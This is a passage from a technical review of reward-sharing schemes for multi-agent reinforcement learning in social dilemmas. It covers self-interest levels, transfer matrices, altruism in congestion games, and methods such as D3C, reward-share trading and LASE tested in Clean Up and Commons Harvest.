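With $c=3$ and $d=1$, the limit is 3/5 for three players, 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred, so each of the hundred players has to give away about 97 per cent of its reward.

An agent's concern for any one other agent doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. At the limit, agent $i$ receives $c/(c+d(n-1))$ of its own reward and $d/(c+d(n-1))$ of each other agent's. The ratio between these shares is always $c$ to $d$, so in this example an agent can count its own reward three times as heavily as anyone else's. It gives away more in total because there are more agents to count. This would do little to reassure an owner whose agent gives away 97 per cent of its reward and relies on 99 others to do the same.

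Whether larger groups must share more reward depends on whether a cooperator's benefit is divided among the other players or given in full to each. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of the other players receives the full benefit. If that benefit is 3, the cooperator gets back $3(1-s)$ however many players there are, so the self-interest level stays at 3/4.

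Apt and Schäfer use a different measure, the selfishness level. They add $\alpha$ times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some welfare-maximising outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If only one outcome maximises welfare, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of the deviator's gain to the welfare lost, over all profitable deviations from that outcome. The table applies both measures to both games, with $c=3$ and $d=1$.

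| Players | Benefit divided: $s$ | Benefit divided: $\alpha$ | Full benefit to each: $s$ | Full benefit to each: $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/26 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/296 |

The two measures give different trends in both games. By the selfishness level, the first game is equally hard at every group size and the second gets easier as the group grows, which is how Apt and Schäfer describe it. By the self-interest level, the first gets much harder and the second stays the same. The trends differ because $\alpha$ multiplies the total payoff, which grows with the group, while $s$ is a proportion of one agent's reward. The self-interest level is more useful when the shared reward must come from the agents themselves.

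Apt and Schäfer also require only one good equilibrium, even if the game has bad ones. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the game's selfishness level is zero, but agents must share a third of their reward before cooperation becomes dominant.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. Each player takes a fraction of a common resource, which is worth less to each of them the more the group takes in total. Welfare is highest when the group takes half. If one player then takes slightly more, that player's gain is roughly proportional to the excess, while the loss in welfare is proportional to its square. The loss shrinks faster than the gain as the excess gets smaller, so some small excess is worth taking under any finite $\alpha$. In terms of reward exchange, only a full team reward removes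 the incentive to take more. Sharp limits such as 3/4 come from games with two discrete actions. When agents can choose how much to overharvest, partial sharing reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it.

Other researchers have modelled the same idea as altruism. In 2008, Po-An Chen and David Kempe proposed a model of road traffic in which each player puts weight $1-\beta$ on its own payoff and $\beta$ on the group's average. According to *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), they proved that equilibria always exist in this model, even if some drivers are spiteful. Willis and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the proportion of its reward that each agent pays into a common fund, which is divided equally among all $n$ agents. Since each agent gets back $1/n$ of what it pays in, $\beta = 1/2$ in a two-player game means that each player keeps 3/4 of its own reward. In *The Robust Price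 of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues instead put weight $1-\gamma$ on a player's own payoff and $\gamma$ on the group's total.

Apt and Schäfer proved that results in any of these models can be converted into the others. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, $s=3/4$, $\alpha=1/2$, $\beta=1/2$ and $\gamma=1/3$ all describe the same threshold. Agents that exchange reward equally have the same incentives as players in these models, so theorems about equally altruistic players also apply to them.

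### Paying only the agents that matter

Equal exchange can waste reward on agents that don't need an incentive. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the symmetrical version, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two agents. In the cyclical version, it gives 3 to the next agent only, with agent 3 giving to agent 1. Under equal exchange, the limit is 3/5 in both versions.

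In the cyclical game, though, each agent is paying one-fifth of its reward to an agent whose actions never affect it. It can stop doing so, pay one-quarter to the agent that does affect it, and keep 3/4. A reward transfer matrix describes such arrangements. The entry $t_{ij}$ is the proportion of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$, so each row belongs to a donor and sums to one. For the cyclical game, the best matrix is

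$$T = \frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rewards an agent receives are in its column. Agent $j$ ends up with $\sum_i t_{ij} r_i$, which in matrix form is

$$r' = T^{\top} r$$

Willis and colleagues omit the transpose and write $r' = Tr$, which gives the right answer only when the matrix is symmetric, as it is under equal exchange. In the cyclical game, $Tr$ would give agent 1 a quarter of agent 3's reward. Agent 1 has no effect on that reward, so by defecting it would gain 3/4 and lose nothing. With the transpose, agent 1 receives a quarter of agent 2's reward. By defecting, it then gains 3/4 but loses a quarter of the 3 that agent 2 loses, which cancels the gain. Their method for finding the matrix uses the columns, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

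That method is a linear program, a standard technique for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It looks for the matrix under which the agent that keeps least keeps as much as possible:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } z \text{ subject to}\quad & t_{ii} \ge z, \qquad 0 \le t_{ij} \le 1, \qquad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1,\\
& \sum_j t_{ji}\,\big[r_j(D, a_{-i}) - r_j(C, a_{-i})\big] \le 0
\end{aligned}$$

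The constraint in the last line must hold for every agent $i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. The bracket is the change in agent $j$'s reward when agent $i$ defects instead of cooperating. The sum of these changes, weighted by agent $i$'s column, is the change in what agent $i$ receives after sharing, and it must not be positive.

With two actions each, $n$ agents need $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ such constraints. Willis and colleagues solved a 17-player game in 86 seconds on a laptop, and the time roughly tripled with each added player. Just writing down a 30-player game would take about 30 billion numbers.

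In the symmetrical game, the program can't improve on 3/5. An agent that keeps 3/5 of its gain from defecting needs shares of the other two agents' rewards that add up to 2/5, since $1.5 \times 2/5 = 3/5$. Each agent therefore needs the equivalent of one full reward, and the three agents have only three rewards to divide. Sharing more with some agents than others helps only when some agents affect an agent more than others do. Willis and colleagues also place players in a circle and halve their influence on one another with each step of distance. With $c=3$ and $d=1$, sharing only with the two nearest neighbours lets each player keep at least 3/7 of its reward however large the circle grows, whereas under equal exchange the proportion falls towards zero.

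Targeting doesn't help when everyone depends on one agent. In the "tycoon" game, one player plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, who don't affect one another. With ten players, the tycoon must share its reward with nine agents and can keep only 1/4 of it, the same as under equal exchange. Each of the nine can also keep only 1/4 of its own reward and must give 1/12 to the tycoon. Each must also give away the remaining 2/3, because keeping it would make defection worthwhile again.

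The dilemma is resolved no matter who gets that money, but the outcomes are very different. If the nine give it all to the tycoon, the tycoon ends up with 27 and each of them with 3. If they divide it among themselves, the tycoon gets 9 and they get 5 each. The tycoon would also get 9 if there were no agreement and everyone defected, so it has no reason to sign the second version. Willis and colleagues suggest giving spare reward to a pseudo-player they call the lawyer, which would use a rule agreed in advance to distribute it among those who cooperated. The agents would still have to bargain over the rule.

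### When enough sharing is not enough

Willis and colleagues prove that equal exchange ($s=1/n$) can resolve any social dilemma. The result relies heavily on their definition of a dilemma, which requires every act of cooperation to raise welfare, regardless of what the others do. Under equal exchange, an agent wants whatever raises welfare, so it cooperates.

They also built a game that breaks this condition, Too Many Cooks in Prison. It is the symmetrical three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, except that everyone's reward drops by 1 if all three choose the same action.

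| Defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome has exactly one defector. Even with a full team reward, which gives all three agents the same goal, no agent can tell whether it should defect, because the game is symmetric and equal exchange keeps it symmetric. If the agents randomize independently, each defects with probability 1/6 in equilibrium, and average welfare is 6.25 rather than the best outcome's 7.

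An unequal matrix can solve this if the agents first agree who will defect. In the matrix that Willis and colleagues found, every agent keeps 3/11 of its reward. The defector gives 4/11 to each of the two cooperators, and each cooperator gives its remaining 8/11 to the other. The defector ends up with about 1.1 and each cooperator with about 3, so each agent would prefer another agent to defect. Clean Up is similar because a group needs some agents at the river but not all of them.

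Agents may also refuse to sign a transfer agreement. In Chicken, each player gets 3 if both sign and cooperate. A player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can refuse to sign, defect and get 4. If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $p$, its expected reward from defecting is $4p$, which is more than 3 when $p$ is above 3/4. Willis and colleagues accept that no transfer agreement in such a game is rational for every belief a player might hold. The problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant, so a player has no reason to expect cooperation without an agreement.

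Sharing can also leave a group stuck in a bad equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can improve anyone's payoff by switching alone, so no amount of sharing gives either a reason to switch.

Partial sharing can even trap agents in a bad outcome that selfish agents would escape. Suppose ten agents use a facility that costs 15 in total, and another that costs 1 is available. The users of each facility split its cost equally. A selfish agent would switch to pay 1 instead of 1.5, and the others would follow. Now suppose each agent keeps only a fraction $s = 2/11$ of its own reward and shares the rest, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1/2$. The first agent to switch would save 0.5 before sharing, but the group would pay 16 instead of 15 while the others stayed. After sharing, that agent's cost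 would rise from 1.5 to about 1.55, so all ten keep using the facility that costs 15.

Chen and colleagues prove how bad this can get. In cost-sharing games of this kind, the worst equilibrium can cost $n/(1-\gamma)$ times the optimum. That is 10 times for ten selfish players and 20 times at $\gamma = 1/2$, with no limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In congestion games, where the cost of a road or machine rises linearly with the number of users, the corresponding figure is

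$$\frac{5+4\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

In congestion games, the worst equilibrium can cost up to 2.5 times the optimum when players are selfish, and up to 3 times when they are fully altruistic. The guarantee for the best equilibrium improves, from at most twice the optimal cost to the optimal cost itself. Altruistic players are reluctant to make any move that hurts others, so more outcomes become stable, both good and bad. However, if every player picks one machine from the same set and all are equally altruistic, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium in which players don't randomise.

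Worst-case figures can exaggerate the danger, because the worst game for selfish players may not be the worst game for altruists. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) examines how a single game changes as all players put more weight on the total. With a very large number of small users, such as drivers in a city, more weight never lowers welfare. With a few players, bad equilibria can appear only at high weights, as in the example of the two facilities. But when the weight rises gradually and players stay with one equilibrium as it shifts, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* finds that concern for others can lower their payoffs only if that equilibrium is unstable, and learning agents are unlikely to settle at an unstable one. In the two-facility example, altruism can keep the ten agents in the expensive facility if they are already there, but it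 doesn't move them into it.

All these results assume that every agent shares equally. If some agents share more than others, the outcome can be worse than if none shared at all. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves this for road traffic. An example with three parallel roads shows why. The travel time on Road 1, in hours, equals the fraction of all drivers using it. Road 2 always takes half an hour and is open only to the first half of the drivers. Road 3 always takes one hour and is open only to the second half.

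If everyone is selfish, the second half of the drivers take road 1, the first half take road 2, and all arrive in half an hour. If the second half are altruistic, they also count the delay they impose on others. They then count road 1 as a full hour, with half an hour for their own delay and half an hour for the delay they add. Road 3, which takes an hour, is no worse by that count, and they would all take it if it were a minute faster. If they do switch, selfish drivers from road 2 fill the space on road 1 until it is as slow as before. The altruists then travel for an hour, nobody travels faster than before, and the average delay rises by 50 per cent.

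Brown shows that altruism can add at most 50 per cent to delay in networks built by joining roads in series and in parallel, when delays grow linearly. The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears when all of it is. This maximum exceeds the 33 per cent that selfishness can add to the optimal delay in such networks. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, have since studied the conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to help. Reward exchange is risky when only some agents join the agreement, because members may hold back for the benefit of others while outsiders take whatever they leave.

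### Measuring the level in Harvest and Clean Up

In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level for games that last thousands of steps by training agents. They used seven agents each in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, and five in Externality Mushrooms. All three environments come from Melting Pot, a public suite for testing multi-agent learning. Each agent learned its own policy with PPO, and the team repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

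They began with selfish agents because a change in these agents' behaviour at some value of $s$ would be good evidence that selfish play was no longer stable there. They first built up each group one agent at a time without any sharing, then lowered $s$ in nine steps and trained for 9,000 episodes at each. Over these steps, the weight an agent gave its own reward relative to one other agent's fell from 20 to 1 to 1 to 1, which is a full team reward.

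To choose the threshold, they found the value of $s$ with the highest average group reward and compared the other values' averages with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ whose average isn't significantly below the highest. The table gives the average group reward for values of $s$ near the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

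| $s$ | Own reward against one other's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 5 to 2 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 5 to 3 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Willis and colleagues put the largest share of its own reward that an agent could keep between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents had to give away about 70 to 75 per cent of their reward, but could still weight their own reward at least twice as heavily as any other agent's.

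The estimate for Commons Harvest is more convincing than the one for Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, the group's reward nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29, and the results become much more consistent across seeds. In Clean Up, the reward rises gradually, and the estimate depends on the statistical threshold. The team rejected any value with a p-value below 0.1, and 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. At the more common threshold of 0.05, they would have accepted 0.29, and the two games would have had the same estimate. The procedure also accepts a value when the test fails to detect a difference, so with only five seeds it may overstate how much of their own reward agents can keep.

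The estimates also measure something slightly different from the theoretical level. Willis and colleagues treat the best group reward their agents reached as full cooperation, but in Commons Harvest one agent harvesting alone collected more than all seven did together. With a full team reward, all the agents would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested, but they never learned to do this. The agents may also still have been picking slightly too much at 0.29, as the theory of graded overharvesting predicts, but by too little for the test to detect.

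The amount of sharing needed also depends on what agents have learned beforehand. Willis and colleagues took agents that had only ever played alone and put them straight into the full group. These agents learned to cooperate even when $s$ was slightly above the estimated range, although they took longer. Without sharing, they did not learn to cooperate. Agents that have already learned to act selfishly therefore seem to need more sharing than agents that haven't. Agents that agree to share before they start learning may be able to keep more of their own rewards.

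In Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not help, and the group's reward fell slightly as $s$ decreased. The gradual build-up had already taught the agents to eat green mushrooms, which benefits even a selfish agent. There was no conflict of interest left for sharing to remove, and sharing probably made each agent's best strategy harder to learn.

Equal exchange rewards cleaning without anyone having to recognise or measure it. In a recording of Clean Up made after training with exchange, one of the three agents that used to leave the river once apples appeared had become a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked. At $s=0.25$, such an agent would receive 1/8 of every apple, or six-sevenths of what the average picker gets.

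### Why a full team reward can do worse

In theory, sharing more than necessary does no harm in a social dilemma, since a full team reward gives every agent an incentive to reach the best outcome for the group. In practice, the agents trained from single-player policies did better at the estimated self-interest level than with a full team reward, and best of all the levels tested. In the main Clean Up experiment, training became unstable in one of the five seeds when $s$ was very low.

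Willis and colleagues suggest that the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to a reward. When seven agents share all rewards equally, each receives 1/7 of the reward for every apple that any of them picks, so most changes in an agent's reward have nothing to do with what it just did. An agent may even become what researchers call "lazy", learning to do nothing because it still receives rewards while the others work. Keeping a larger part of its own reward gives an agent a clearer signal about its own actions.

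Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a larger effect. They trained six PPO agents in Clean Up, in three teams of two, with eight seeds. Each agent learned from a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. They call the weights, which add up to one, the agent's credo.

| Weight on own, team and group reward | Average reward per agent |
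|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 |

Moving a fifth of the weight from the group's reward to the agent's own raised the average by 33 per cent. The group average includes a sixth of the agent's own reward, so this credo is equivalent to reward exchange at $s = 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 1/3$. An agent with this credo weights its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as each other agent's. This is close to the estimates of Willis and colleagues, although Radke and colleagues varied the weights only in steps of 0.2 and used a different version of the game.

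With a full team reward, the group typically settled on four cleaners and two pickers, although two cleaners were enough to supply four pickers. All six agents would have gained if two cleaners had switched to picking, so their incentives were right, but they failed to learn the better split. At $s=1/3$, an agent received twice as much for an apple it picked itself as it did under the full team reward, and groups usually found the better split. Radke and colleagues also attribute the difference to credit assignment, but they did not test this hypothesis directly.

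Sharing only within teams worked almost as well. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, an agent kept 60 per cent of its reward and gave the other 40 per cent to its teammate. Two of the three teams typically divided into a cleaner and a picker, while both members of the third picked apples. Radke and colleagues rate this outcome as highly equal, but the weights imply a noticeable gap. If all four pickers collect the same amount, each cleaner receives 40 per cent of one picker's harvest, its teammate 60 per cent, and each member of the third team 100 per cent. The third team benefits from both cleaners' work but shares no reward with them. The cleaners are probably still better off than without sharing, since fully selfish groups earned the least in the experiment.

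Learning agents can also cooperate more than their incentives require. Radke and colleagues put 25 agents in five teams and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents trained only on their team's reward had nothing to gain from helping outsiders, yet almost all learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. Across nine settings that varied the payoff lost by cooperating and how agents were paired, eight favoured defection, but agents with a pure team reward learned to cooperate in five. The calculated thresholds apply to agents that reliably find their best response, and agents that learn by trial and error can end up cooperating more or less than that.

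In all these experiments, the researchers chose the proportions and kept them fixed during each training run. Radke and colleagues suggested adjusting them during training instead, and *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) extends their model so that agents adjust their own.

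## Agents that learn or trade their stakes in each other

A designer who fixes the sharing proportions has to find good ones first. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI raised the proportions by hand while training OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. Each agent began by keeping 76 per cent of its own reward and ended by receiving a fifth of every agent's. Other researchers have let the agents adjust or trade the proportions while they learn. Each agent then has to discover, while the others are still changing their behaviour, that giving reward away can benefit it.

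### The price of anarchy

Gemp and colleagues start from a standard measure of how much a group loses through selfishness. They work with losses, such as travel times, which agents try to make as small as possible. The price of anarchy is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total loss}}$$

A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as perfect coordination. The figures of 2.5 and 3 given earlier for congestion games are upper limits on this ratio.

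A small road network shows how the ratio can rise above 1. Four drivers travel from S to E, two of them through A and two through B, and each takes 65 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut from A to B. All four drivers end up using it, and the trip now takes 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. The following travel times would produce these figures:

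| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S to A | 10 for each driver using it |
| A to E | 45 |
| S to B | 45 |
| B to E | 10 for each driver using it |
| A to B (shortcut) | 0 |

The first driver to leave the A route for the shortcut takes 50 minutes instead of 65, but adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already using the road from B to E. As before, the driver's own loss includes only the 15 minutes saved, not the 20 minutes added to the others' trips.

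### How D3C adjusts the weights

In D3C, each agent controls its own row of a matrix $A$, which divides losses the way the reward transfer matrix described earlier divides rewards. After sharing, the losses are $f^A = A^{\top} f$. Every agent starts with 99 per cent of the weight on itself.

Ideally, the agents would choose $A$ to minimise the price of anarchy. But to calculate it they would need to know both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is impractical in any large game. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the short stretch between the agents' current policies and the policies they will have after their next learning step. Within that stretch, if losses are positive and change smoothly, the price of anarchy is at most approximately

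$$\max_i\left\{1+\Delta t\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A + \frac{\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\, f_i^A}\right)\right\}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, $\Delta t$ is the size of the learning step, and $\bar\mu$ is a user-chosen constant. The first term in the inner brackets is the proportional rate at which agent $i$'s loss is changing. If $\bar\mu = 1$, the second term is the rate at which agent $i$'s own learning would reduce that loss if no other agent changed. The two terms then cancel unless the other agents' learning affects agent $i$. The remainder is the harm this learning does to agent $i$, so the bound is closely related to the externality.

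The bound is differentiable, which means that an agent can calculate which small change in its weights would lower it. In practice, Gemp and colleagues use a simpler version that also works when losses are negative:

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i - \eta\,\nabla_{A_i}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d f_i^A}{dt}+\epsilon\right)$$

An agent keeps its weights while its loss is falling faster than a threshold set by the constant $\epsilon$, and changes them otherwise. Gemp and colleagues compare the rule to win-stay, lose-shift, a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

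Calculating this gradient exactly would require every agent to differentiate the others' loss functions. In reinforcement learning, each agent uses trial and error instead:

1. It changes its weights slightly in a random direction.
2. It trains with the new weights for a random number of steps, while all agents broadcast their rewards to one another.
3. If its return has fallen, it moves its weights in the opposite direction. If its return has risen by enough, it makes no update.

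An agent's row determines what it gives away, but its own result depends on its column, which contains what the others give it. An agent free to choose its row would gain in the short run by keeping all its rewards while still receiving a share of everyone else's. D3C therefore depends on agents following the update rule.

### How close D3C comes to the best outcome

In the Braess network, ordinary gradient descent led the four drivers to the 80-minute equilibrium, while D3C brought the average trip close to 65 minutes. D3C also shortened trips on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma with graded actions, D3C reduced the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 1. This game is a mild test, because the total loss at the selfish equilibrium is only 11 per cent above the minimum.

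Three further tests used reinforcement learning. In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table, and the prey next to the predator can escape only if the other prey moves out of the way. A prey loses 0.01 reward for moving and 1 for being next to the predator. A selfish prey has no reason to move for the other, but with D3C the pair came close to the highest possible return.

In Coins, each of two agents earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but when it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. D3C agents came close to full cooperation, but in one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins and then learned to cooperate again. During the relapse, they shifted weight towards their own rewards. Gemp and colleagues saw similar swings under various settings.

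In Clean Up with five agents, D3C agents earned more than selfish learners, both as a group and individually. Agents trained directly on the group's total always split into three pickers and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing. D3C agents took turns, so all of them earned something.

None of this guarantees that agents reach the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which no mechanism can always combine maximum welfare, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and equilibrium behaviour. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget, meaning that sharing neither creates nor destroys reward.

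Willis and colleagues describe D3C as improving the worst local equilibrium, and this restriction to local equilibria is its main weakness. Agents that compare only neighbouring policies can miss a better outcome that requires several of them to change at once. In Apt and Schäfer's example, for instance, two players earn nothing unless both switch to A. The update rule also makes it hard to stop at the right time. If $\epsilon$ is zero, agents stop adjusting their weights whenever their losses settle, even at a bad equilibrium. A positive $\epsilon$ keeps them adjusting, but in the trial-and-error version it can also disturb weights that were already good.

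### Buying a stake in another agent

Shareholders care about a company's profits because they own part of them. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, a 2022 workshop paper by Schmid, Kölle and Matheis, applies this idea to learning agents. Each agent starts with all the shares in its own future reward and can trade some of them for shares in another agent's.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma uses penalties. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 and costs the other player 2. Suppose agent 2 holds a stake $m$ in agent 1's reward, and agent 1 holds a stake $n$ in agent 2's. If agent 2 defects, it keeps $1-n$ of the gain and bears $2m$ of the harm, so it does better by cooperating when

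$$2m + n > 1$$

With equal stakes, each agent needs to hold just over a third of the other's reward.

Getting agents to make the trade is harder because no payoff in this game is positive, so agent 2 would refuse a stake in agent 1 even if it were free. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a broker that knows both agents' expected rewards, takes no profit, and sets a price at which neither agent loses by trading. Here the price is negative, so the seller pays the buyer to take the stake. When they iterated the equations for this market, both agents' stakes rose to the 50 per cent cap and cooperation became stable within 100 episodes. The simulation included no reinforcement learning and assumed a very well-informed broker.

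The learning experiments had no broker. Agents swapped equal proportions of their rewards, and only when both chose to. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in a later version of the paper with the same title, describe how trading adds actions and states to the game. At each step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect and whether to buy back its own shares, buy the other agent's shares or do neither, so it has six possible actions instead of two. Agents must also keep track of who owns what, which raises the number of states from 4 to 36 when they trade in blocks of 50 per cent, and to 132 with blocks of 10 per cent.

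| Rule in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Joint reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Rewards always split equally | −2 |
| Rewards split only in rounds when both agents choose to | −4 |
| Trading in blocks of 50 per cent | −2 |
| Trading in blocks of 10 per cent | −2 |

The third and fourth rules both require consent, but only the fourth produced cooperation, probably because a traded stake lasts. When agents decide whether to share in each round, one of them can defect and refuse to share at the same time. After a trade, it can't get its shares back unless the other agent agrees, so it bears part of the harm if it defects. Learning was still slow, and when the agents traded in 50 per cent blocks, they first drifted towards mutual defection. With 10 per cent blocks, they ended up keeping about 40 per cent of their own reward, although they could have kept 60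 per cent and still had an incentive to cooperate.

### Trading in Clean Up

For Clean Up, Schmid and colleagues replaced continuous trading with a single decision before each episode, which was closer to a vote on the level of reward exchange than to a market. Each agent proposed a percentage of its own reward to keep, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. The highest proposal applied to everyone, so any agent could veto sharing by proposing 100 per cent.

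They compared this rule with independent learners, with an equal split of all rewards, and with LIO, a method in which agents learn how much reward to give one another. They also tested a common pool that each agent could choose to join.

| Rule | Two agents, 7-by-7 map | Three agents, 10-by-10 map |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Joint reward stays very low | Joint reward stays very low, and nobody specialises in cleaning |
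| LIO | One cleans and one picks | No clear roles, and joint reward does not rise |
| Equal split | One cleans and one picks | Clear roles, which differ between runs |
| Highest proposal applies | One cleans and one picks; joint reward about 11 | One agent specialises in cleaning; joint reward about 7 |
| Optional common pool | Not tested | Nobody learns to clean |

With three agents, the vote did better than LIO, but Schmid and colleagues were unsure whether the rewards of 11 and 7 were stable. The common pool failed, which fits the earlier results on partial membership. If two agents pool their rewards and one of them cleans, the third can stay out of the pool and keep every apple it picks.

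The agents' roles settled down, but with three agents, the proportion of reward they kept wandered like a random walk. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more training, may have been unable to find a good proportion, or may have done equally well with any proportion within a certain range. The last explanation fits the theory, since all values of $s$ below the self-interest level give agents the same reason to cooperate. The wandering would then be harmless as long as $s$ stayed below that level.

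In the later version, Kölle and colleagues still leave open whether agents can always find a stable allocation. They propose testing a broker with an order book, which would match offers to buy and sell shares. One-for-one swaps work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both agents' rewards are worth the same. In Clean Up, a picker that swaps half its reward with a full-time cleaner receives nothing in return, because the cleaner earns no reward of its own. The picker gains only if the cleaner responds by cleaning more, and it has to learn this from apples that grow much later.

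### Letting each situation set the weights

The right amount of sharing can also change from moment to moment. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) let agents change their weights at every step, but allow them to share only with their neighbours in a network. Agent $j$ gives a proportion $w_{ji}$ of its reward to agent $i$, so agent $i$ trains on

$$r_i^w = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} w_{ji}\, r_j$$

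where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains agent $i$ and its neighbours. Each agent has two policies. A high-level policy looks at the situation and decides how to divide the agent's reward. A low-level policy then chooses the agent's action in the game, taking into account the proportions it will receive from its neighbours.

The low-level policy is trained to maximise the agent's own reward after sharing, while the high-level policy is trained to maximise the total reward of all agents, given how the low-level policies respond. Training alternates between the two. An exact update of the high-level policy would include how the changed weights affect the other agents' future learning, but Yi and colleagues leave this term out to save computation.

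The experiments used a game called Jungle and two traffic simulations in which each agent controls the lights at one junction. Jungle has 20 agents and 12 pieces of food. Eating gives a reward of 1, while attacking another agent gives 2 but takes 4 from the victim. The table compares the full method with the same learning algorithm without reward sharing, and with a version whose weights stay fixed.

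| | No sharing | Fixed weights | Learned weights | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle: average reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 36-junction grid: red lights per vehicle at each junction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Part of Shenzhen, 33 junctions: same measure | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Fixed weights helped little or not at all, so most of the improvement came from adapting the weights. In the grid, most agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, when a queue at one junction was more likely to affect the next. They shared the most during the heavier rush hour.

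These results are good evidence that flexible sharing helps a group whose designer wants to maximise its total reward. They don't show that self-interested agents would choose to share, because the policy that sets the weights is optimised for the group's total reward. This policy does much the same job as the tax planner in LOPT, except that each agent has its own part of the planner.

### Rewarding agents that help

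LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* by Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), bases each agent's weights on how the others treat it. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ the proportion

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a'_j} \pi(a'_j)\, Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)}{(n-1)\,(Q_i^{\max} - Q_i^{\min})}$$

$Q_i(a)$ is the return that agent $i$ expects after the joint action $a$. The sum is the average return agent $i$ would have expected if agent $j$ had chosen each action $a'_j$ with the predicted probability $\pi(a'_j)$. The denominator contains the difference between the highest and lowest returns agent $i$ could have expected, depending on agent $j$'s action, and it limits each gift to $1/(n-1)$ of the giver's reward. If the result is negative, agent $i$ gives nothing.

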